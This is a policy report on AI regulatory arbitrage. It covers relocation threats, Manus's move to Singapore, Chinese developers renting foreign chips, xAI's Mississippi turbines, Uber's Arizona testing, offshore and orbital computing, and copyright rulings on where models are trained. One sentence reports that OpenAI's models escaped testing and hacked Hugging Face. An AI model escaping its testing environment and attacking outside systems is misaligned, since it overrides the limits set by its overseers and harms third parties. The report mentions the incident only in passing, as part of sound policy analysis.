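OpenAI's best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and OpenAI still serves customers there. Leaving would have meant withdrawing from the EU market rather than moving OpenAI's headquarters, so it would not have been regulatory arbitrage.

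Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that people and companies would leave the state. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it was not limited to companies headquartered in the state.

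Wiener's reply matters because the export controls that Redwood describes do not stop a company from moving to Texas. A law based on where a company does business protects California because the company keeps its duties even if it moves its head office. The state could still have lost jobs and tax revenue if managers had moved out of anger or misjudged what the law covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody can know how many developers would have left. California then passed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and Illinois has since enacted another. These laws mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents.

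The two largest independent developers later asked California for stricter rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 asked the state to strengthen the law after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

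Both companies may have had selfish reasons to ask for a tougher version of SB 53. OpenAI needed to repair its reputation after the hack, and a large company can benefit from rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. But a company planning to escape SB 53 by leaving would have had little reason to ask for this.

Developers' behavior is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a strict law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, finds that the bills that passed were the modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did. Earlier versions of California's and New York's bills required outside evaluations of models, but both bills dropped the requirement before becoming law. Illinois kept it, but no major frontier developer has its headquarters there, so the state has little to lose if one objects.

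A developer may also be able to avoid these laws without moving. SB 53 covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that can build a strong model with less computing stays outside the law. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above that threshold, made by xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

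### Invitations and surveys in 2026

The main talk of relocation in early 2026 came from governments trying to attract Anthropic. In February the US defense secretary demanded that the company drop contract terms barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the secretary declared it a "supply chain risk". A German politician, Matthias Mieves, then urged Germany and the EU to offer the company a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reported that London's mayor had also invited it. British officials, meanwhile, worked on proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing.

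Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, called Mieves's plan a very nice idea but unrealistic in a report by the German broadcaster DW (*AI*, 2026). Anthropic's main investors include Amazon and Google, and Abbou feared that a move would endanger the company's contracts and access to cash.

Even if Anthropic had accepted, its move would have been a poor example of escaping safety rules, because the company was resisting a demand to allow more dangerous uses of its models. Mieves argued that its concern for individuals suited European law. Austria has also tried to attract leading AI companies to the EU, and *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) presents Europe's legal stability as an advantage over Washington's unpredictable interventions. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules back* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some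 American AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation called the government's improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Companies may therefore prefer a country with more rules if those rules are predictable.

Surveys add little about frontier developers. Tech Nation's survey on moving headquarters abroad covered British company founders in general, and a founder "considering" a move may have hired lawyers or only thought about it once. The survey is evidence of intention at most, and it does not separate AI safety rules from other reasons to leave. One such reason, according to Abbou, is that German AI companies struggle to find money to grow at home, so some go to the United States. This is one industry leader's view, but Abbou represents about 600 such companies.

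### Manus and the limits of a new address

Manus, an AI company that began in Beijing, changed countries. In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research on its own. That July it announced that it had moved its office to Singapore, and it closed most of its Chinese operations. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it in December for about $2 billion.

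Manus's likely reasons for moving to Singapore had little to do with AI safety. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that the company was responding to American pressure. US rules bar most American investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury was reportedly examining a funding round that included a Silicon Valley investor. A Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that the United States keeps from Chinese companies. Manus resembles Esso's tankers in Danzig more than ordinary ships under flags of convenience, because it changed nationality to avoid measures aimed at its old one.

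China refused to treat Manus as foreign. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that on January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Manus's sale to Meta complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and investment abroad. Authorities noted that the company still relied on Chinese staff and technology, and they barred its two cofounders from leaving China. On April 27, China's main planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal.

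Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) noted that it was unclear at the time whether China could block the sale of a company no longer based there. In practice it could, and Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world".

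By October Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent. It planned to hire in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may leave for Singapore, as China Economic Review (2026) reported in *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*. A reflagged ship comes under its new flag state's authority, but Manus gained only a Singapore address. Its founders were within China's reach, and no treaty required China to respect the move.

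Manus's move was real, and rules on investment and chips probably caused it. Nothing in the record suggests that Singapore checked the safety of AI models less carefully than China did. The company kept its access to foreign customers, which was much of the reason for moving. The move was an unsuccessful attempt at arbitrage between national security rules, rather than an escape from AI safety regulation.

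Gordon thinks Manus may not have been particularly strategic for China. If so, a government would probably go further to keep a leading developer, which supports Redwood's argument. Gordon also expects some Chinese founders to respond by setting up abroad from the start. This would be much harder to detect than a move, because no headquarters would relocate and there would be no sale for a government to block.

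### Why a threat can work when nobody leaves

A politician who hears a threat cannot see the company's real plans. Voters would notice if a famous employer left, whereas they may never learn of an accident that a stricter law prevented. A politician who weighs only the money would drop a provision if

p·L > B

Here p is the chance that the company leaves because of the provision, L is what the state would lose, and B is the value of the provision. With invented figures, a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $200 million. The state would therefore drop a provision worth $150 million, even though the company had a 98 percent chance of staying. Companies have good reason to exaggerate the threat, because it is easy to make and they gain a lot if the provision is dropped.

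Redwood concludes that frontier developers will not be able to bargain by threatening to relocate. That may be too optimistic, because whether a threat works depends on what politicians believe. The conclusion is also less relevant to state officials, who worry about companies moving to another state.

Some lobbying does not depend on whether companies can relocate. In 2025 Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. Showing that companies cannot leave would not disprove this, because the warning is that they will stay and fall behind.

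It is harder to show that threats to leave have weakened a particular law. CSIS attributes the loss of the outside evaluations to industry opposition, which included many arguments besides the threat to leave. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Fear of losing companies may have contributed, but a governor would have little reason to admit giving in to such a threat.

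## Case reports of computing and testing moved to places with looser rules

A company that cannot move its headquarters may still be able to move one activity. In AI, Chinese developers have done this on the largest scale by training models on American chips located outside China.

### How Chinese developers rent American chips

Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced AI chips. The ban applied to the movement of goods, so the need for a license depended on where a chip was going and who would receive it. A developer in Beijing can still use the chips by signing a contract with a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. It sends its software and training data there over the internet, trains the model on the data center's chips, and downloads the finished weights.

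On November 6, 2026, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law still did not stop cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. But in May 2026 the Commerce Department had confirmed that anyone supplying advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license, even if the subsidiary is outside China, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore be part of a violation if it bought a server for its office in Thailand, but might not be if it rented the same server from a Thai company.

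Most of the known cases involve Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said this broke the export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. By early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe. It also had, but later dropped, a $150 million deal to use chips in an Indonesian data center.

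According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported that a local firm, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. In late November the United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist, along with the Singaporean company Megaspeed and five other related firms. American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips into China. That would be smuggling, which was already illegal, whereas renting out chips that stay in Johor was at worst legally ambiguous.

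The evidence for individual cases is weak, coming mostly from an official's accusation and unnamed sources. The practice as a whole is better established, since the US government wrote a rule to stop it, and Malaysian lenders and data center operators have since acted as if much of their business depended on the practice.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule closes the gap between buying GPUs and renting access to them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the details.

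Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2023, has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is very low for training a frontier model. The largest AI data center operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

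Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's job among several small sites. The rule also covers chips bought for another purpose and later turned over to Chinese customers, and American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

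The rule puts its conditions on the chip rather than on logging in, which lets the department avoid some of the doubt about whether remote use is an export. The rule is weaker for chips that are already abroad. Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat is less effective against an operator that is satisfied with its current chips than against one that wants to buy the next generation. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the department's assertions about the legality of earlier deals are open to challenge.

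A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are mostly exempt. The rule also formally repeals the unenforced January 2025 control on exporting model weights.

Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal the same week the department announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal's $150 million would rent about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at late November's price of about $7.19 an hour per chip. People familiar with the company say it usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation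 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This forecast is the best available measure of how much a Chinese developer depends on foreign data centers, but it comes from unnamed sources who may have wanted to make the rule look either effective or harmful. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. One source blamed these safeguards for part of the delay to the next large model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, and expected the chip rule to delay it further, perhaps into 2027. Losing access to chips also gives companies a strong reason to need fewer of them, and Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

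The Chinese cases fit the four tests for regulatory arbitrage well. Computing that would otherwise have stayed in China went abroad, and export controls are the obvious cause, since a company that could buy the same chips for a data center at home would have little reason to rent them in Johor. Renting chips also involved less oversight than buying them. The fourth test needs some adjustment, because the developers kept access to American technology, which mattered more than access to American customers.

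These companies were escaping export controls, not AI safety rules. An export license depends on who will use a chip and for what. The controls exist to limit China's military and technological power, and they don't require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous. China's rules for chatbots still applied to whatever these companies offered at home, wherever they had trained it.

The American response is based on a company's real owner rather than its local address, an approach that the 1986 treaty on ship registration tried and failed to establish for ships. Governments had no product that every shipowner needed and only one country's allies could supply, whereas the United States can act alone as long as developers want Nvidia's chips. Even so, a founder who sets up in Singapore from the start, with no parent company in China, would fall outside the definition of a Chinese customer.

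### Why data centers went to Malaysia and the Gulf

Malaysia's data centers serve many customers besides Chinese developers. The country had 117 of them in November 2026, with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

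Land and electricity explain much of this. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used too much of both, and nearby Johor had plenty. The pause was a rule that pushed an industry across a border, but its purpose was to save power and land. Later the chip controls brought in Chinese customers. A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

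Bankers were nervous even before the rule came out, and by November 13 they had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. A property consultant in Johor said that funders had become more selective rather than pulling out, and that projects relying on Chinese customers would struggle to find funding.

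Malaysia's government told data centers not to host or serve the seven blacklisted firms, and said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Barbados and Palau responded similarly when Western governments objected to the sanctioned tankers on their registers. American companies are Malaysia's largest foreign investors, and its data centers need American chips, so Malaysia would lose more from a reputation for leniency than it would gain from the Chinese business.

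In the Gulf, the main attractions are capital and energy. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) predicted that xAI would build a large data center in Saudi Arabia because the company needed tens of billions of dollars and already had Gulf funds among its investors. The paper also noted the country's abundant land and power. Two months later, xAI and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for a 500-megawatt site. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 had announced a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025.

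Every such project needs American permission because it uses American chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A developer that trains in Abu Dhabi therefore has a host that is subject to US oversight, while shipowners who moved to Liberia's registry faced no comparable oversight.

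No public evidence shows that a developer chose Malaysia or the Gulf to avoid an AI safety law, and it is hard to identify a law that such a move would have avoided. California's SB 53, for example, applies wherever the chips are. Most of the chips are also still in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15 percent. The survey covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and the Gulf's share may have grown since it was done in March 2025.

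These facts do not rule out future arbitrage. A data center that a company built in the desert for cheap power would still be there if the company's home government later restricted large training runs. But such a restriction would probably come from the United States, which could also make it a condition of the chip license.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A shortage of electricity also led to a much shorter move. In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

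In early 2025 xAI applied for an air pollution permit for 15 permanent turbines. Environmental lawyers then flew over the site and found 35 turbines already there, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The county health department granted the permit that July, despite what Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) describes as months of intense public opposition. A county board voted six to one in December to uphold it.

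By then xAI was building Colossus 2, also in Memphis but close to the Mississippi border. It put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the border, at a former power plant in Southaven. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that it needed no air permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The regulator counted 46 temporary turbines in May 2026 and 69 by July. The plant could then generate about 1,775 megawatts, making it one of the largest in the state.

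Analysts have inferred xAI's motive from the timing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called the Mississippi site a "genius move" after the opposition in Tennessee. Epoch AI more cautiously writes that xAI went there "possibly to secure faster approval". Speed was valuable, since by one estimate an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. But an old power plant a few miles from the data center would have been a sensible place for turbines under any rules.

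It is also uncertain whether Mississippi was laxer than Memphis. The Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper, reported that the Memphis turbines had run under a similar 364-day term. A US senator quoted an xAI manager describing the Southaven plan as a copy and paste from Colossus 1. Crossing the state line may have given the company a regulator that agreed in advance and a public that had not yet organized.

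The Clean Air Act is federal, so the same law applied in both places. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said that temporary turbines may need permits if their emissions are high enough. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April under a provision that lets citizens enforce the act. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit threatened AI innovation and national security.

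On October 19 the court held that the department had no power to end the lawsuit, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which is on the plaintiffs' side. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case continues, and the court has not yet ordered any penalty.

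Mississippi has meanwhile legalized most of what the company wanted. In March 2026 it approved 41 permanent turbines at the site, a decision that the NAACP (2026) and other groups have appealed. In July it agreed on a timetable for removing the turbines it had described as temporary. The company, now called SpaceXSI, says in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* that all 69 will be gone by July 2027. By then some of them will have powered the data center for most of its first two years.

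The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay about $41 million a day for capacity at the two Colossus data centers. That is revenue, not profit, but the difference may help explain why a company in a hurry would install turbines before settling whether they need permits.

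The case clearly meets the first and last tests, since xAI generated power in another state and sent the electricity back to Tennessee. Permits are one of several plausible reasons for the move, and it is doubtful that oversight differed between the two states. In any case, the rule concerned smog, and the same AI laws applied to Grok, the model xAI trains in Memphis, wherever the gas was burned.

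### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

Uber's 2016 dispute with California concerned the safety of an AI system. On December 14, the company began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The application cost $150, and about 20 companies already had permits. Permit holders had to train their test drivers, carry $5 million in insurance, report crashes, and publish how often a human had to take control.

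Uber refused to apply for a California permit to test its self-driving cars, arguing that they did not count as autonomous because they could not yet drive without a person monitoring them. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto a truck for Arizona, which required no special permit or reports. Governor Doug Ducey, who had issued an order in 2015 to encourage such testing, welcomed the company with "open arms and wide open roads" and contrasted his state with California's bureaucracy.

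On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, at times as a vehicle or an unknown object, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. It had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The employee in the driver's seat had been watching a television show on her phone.

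In November 2019 the board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing the risks when they apply for permission to test, and that the state have experts review the plan. The governor had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Arizona program in May 2018.

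This case passes all four tests. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona, and the dates and its own statements leave little doubt that California's permit requirement was the reason. Arizona required less than California did. Uber kept selling ordinary rides in California throughout, and in March 2017 it gave in, obtained the permit and resumed testing there as well.

It is less clear whether the move led to Herzberg's death. California's permit would have allowed the same car with a single driver, and it did not require an outside review of the software or the company's safety plan. Its training and reporting requirements might have exposed some of Uber's problems earlier, but the board did not say they would have prevented the crash. Much of what the board described, including a company in a hurry, a bored operator and a disabled backup, would have been familiar to Perrow from his study of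 ships.

Uber could move easily because it was testing a small fleet with few fixed costs, and because the rule applied only within one state. It also wanted to use Arizona's roads rather than sell to people there. A developer of language models rarely needs to test on the public in a particular place, so it has less reason to move a prototype elsewhere. The closest equivalent would be a company that first releases an unfinished model in a country with no testing rules and later releases it at home.

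### Computing at sea and in orbit

Some people have hoped to move computing outside national territory altogether. In 2000 a company called HavenCo put servers on Sealand, an old wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claim independence, and offered to host data beyond the reach of governments. It attracted few customers and closed within the decade. In 2023 an art project called Del Complex announced barges in international waters where developers could train AI models free of regulation, and some readers took the announcement seriously.

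Actual computing at sea has stayed close to shore. Microsoft sank 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in 2018, raised them two years later and eventually dropped the project. Chinese companies have built underwater data centers off Hainan and Shanghai. In 2025, the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and a Turkish partner announced plans to convert a ship into a floating data center and open it in 2027. The attractions are cold water, available power and quick construction.

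A data center at sea is still subject to national law. A country has sovereignty over the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and jurisdiction over economic installations up to 200. Beyond that, a floating data center registered as a ship would be subject to the law of its flag state, so its owner could register it under a flag of convenience. But the owner would still need chips, a cable or satellite link, and paying customers, all of which some government on land can cut off. The owner would also have to pay for power and repairs in the middle of an ocean.

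Computing in orbit has attracted more money. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to run and train small models. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, and in June it raised $75 billion by selling shares, though it has many other uses for the money. One H100 has less than a millionth of the computing power of Colossus 2, so a frontier developer could not yet train its models in space.

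Supporters of data centers in space mostly cite constant sunlight and the difficulty of getting land, power and permits on Earth. The Southaven case shows why developers might want a site with no neighbors. Moving to space would be a way around zoning boards and air pollution rules, but there is no sign that anyone is planning it to avoid tests of AI models.

Space law is closer to the law of ships than anything that applies to AI on the ground, but it has fewer gaps. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each country must authorize and continually supervise what its companies do in space. Only a "launching state" can register a satellite, meaning a country that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. This requires a genuine link between the satellite and the country that registers it, which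 has never been clearly defined in shipping law.

A small country could still qualify as a launching state by arranging a launch for a foreign company, so an orbital flag of convenience is possible in theory. But if the rocket took off from Florida, the United States would also be a launching state and would remain liable for damage the satellite caused on Earth. The launch would also need a U.S. license, which the government could refuse.

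## Court rulings and release decisions on where models are trained and released

A developer can choose which country's law governs its training by renting chips in an ordinary data center there. Courts have so far considered this mainly in copyright cases, because training starts with downloading and storing copies of text or images for the software to learn from. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs only the copying done there. If a company copies a London photographer's pictures in Oregon, the photographer normally has to rely on American law, even if the company sells the finished model in London.

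### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Stability, an English company, accepted that the training data included at least some of Getty's images. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped its training claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Stability had always said the training ran on Amazon servers abroad. Since Getty no longer disputed this, the judge made no finding on it.

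University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train models outside the UK without being subject to British copyright law. Where they train could matter because British law has no explicit exception for commercial text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works), according to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty’s UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*. But the court in Getty's case did not decide whether training in Britain would have been illegal, so it is uncertain how much liability a company avoids by training elsewhere.

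Getty then relied on a British rule that treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops dealers from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion's weights. Stability replied that an article had to be a physical object, and that the weights were not a copy of anything.

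The judge held that an electronic file can be an article, but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. In an earlier case, the court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held copied Sony data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures, even briefly, because training had only adjusted the weights in response to the pictures.

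Getty warned that companies could copy works abroad and bring the results into Britain. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that was not itself a copy. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), a different decision could have made every generative model trained on unlicensed work an infringement when someone downloaded it in the UK.

The judgment also states that if this interpretation were wrong, downloading the weights to a British computer would count as importing them. Using the model through a website run from foreign servers would not count, because no copy would enter the country. Even if Getty had won completely, the import rule would therefore have covered developers that publish their weights but not those that keep the weights abroad and sell access, as most American frontier developers do.

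Getty did win a narrow trademark claim, because some versions of Stable Diffusion had given British users pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Training abroad was no defense, since the infringement lay in what the model produced for people in Britain. A safety law could likewise apply to what a model produces for a country's users, wherever it was trained.

In a short ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court of Justice allowed Getty to appeal on the import rule because no court had considered the question and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

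Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that, a week after the English judgment, a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than the user who asked for them, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The court also found that the model had memorized the lyrics and so contained copies of them, whereas Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures. If a model does contain copies, the reasoning that defeated Getty's import claim would not apply to it.

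Nothing in the English case shows that Stability used foreign servers to avoid British copyright law. The company said it wanted to offer computing to academics and other nonprofit researchers, and the lead researchers on the first version worked in Germany. Stability rented the servers from Amazon, an obvious supplier for a startup that needed many chips. Getty has also sued Stability in the United States, so training outside Britain did not let the company escape copyright law entirely.

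### Countries that permit more copying

Japan has one of the most permissive copyright rules for AI training. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis and other uses in which nobody enjoys the work. A developer needs no license, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, for instance if the developer copies a database that the owner sells for data analysis. Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021, but it requires the developer to have lawful access to the works.

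In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which courts apply case by case. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that copying by the AI company Ross Intelligence to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Ross had used Thomson Reuters material to build a competing legal research tool. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, even though the judge had found that training on books could be fair use.

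No developer is publicly known to have chosen a country for training because of its copyright law. Frontier developers have built their largest data centers mostly in the United States rather than in Japan or Singapore, even though US law is less certain and damages can be enormous. Power, chips and capital evidently matter more to them than copyright law.

However, developers can copy training data in one country and train models in another, which makes this form of arbitrage cheaper than moving a data center. Stable Diffusion's training images came from a list of 5.85 billion web links and captions assembled by LAION, a German nonprofit. A developer could also have a partner collect and clean its data in a permissive country and then train elsewhere, although any further copies would be subject to the law of the country where the developer made them. An outsider would find it difficult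 to detect such an arrangement, let alone prove the reason for it.

### The EU's attempt to ignore the place of training

The EU tried to close this gap in its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' right to opt out of commercial data mining. The European Commission's *Recital 106* applies this duty to any such model on the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the purpose as preventing regulatory arbitrage.

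A recital is part of a law's preamble, so it can help explain the binding articles but cannot create new duties. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais argues that this recital goes further than the article it is meant to explain. If a developer copies works in Japan, Japanese law determines whether the copying is legal. Selling the finished model in Paris involves no further copying for training, so it does not infringe EU copyright.

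Eleonora Rosati argues that copying is an essential part of a process that ends with Europeans using the model, so EU law may apply to all of it. Quintais replies that both copyright law and the AI Act treat training and selling as separate acts. Alexander Peukert proposes a compromise in which the duty would depend on whether the developer collected material from servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright law already leads to much the same result, because copying from a European server has a clear connection with Europe.

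If Quintais is right, a developer that ignores European opt-outs while training abroad might break the AI Act without infringing copyright. The regulator could then act, but a newspaper could not win damages for infringement. Quintais also doubts that it makes sense to punish a developer for not respecting EU copyright when it has obeyed the copyright law that applied to it. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, likewise finds that foreign developers are uncertain about their duties because the EU's global ambitions conflict with the territorial limits of copyright.

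The AI Act's copyright duties also leave out organizations that copy works but only prepare datasets, such as LAION, because the duties apply to model developers. The first draft of the EU's code of practice for developers tried to address this by asking them to check whether their data suppliers had respected opt-outs. Quintais considers such voluntary commitments more promising than the recital, since a company can agree to follow European standards wherever it trains. But a company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did with the final code in July 2025.

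A Hungarian publisher's case against Google gives the EU's highest court a chance to settle part of the dispute. Preiss (2026) reports in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* that the court examined whether training abroad escapes EU copyright rules at a hearing in March 2026. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) objected to some of the questions from the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, whose opinion does not bind the judges.

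Szpunar's opinion came out on November 3, and the case is still pending. He found that a chatbot that retrieves press articles in real time and reuses them may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. If the judges agree, a European publisher may be able to sue over an answer shown in Budapest without finding out where Google trained the model.

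### Products withheld from strict markets

Some companies have responded to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. The best-known cases mostly ended within a year.

| Product | Where and when the company withheld it | Reason | How it ended |
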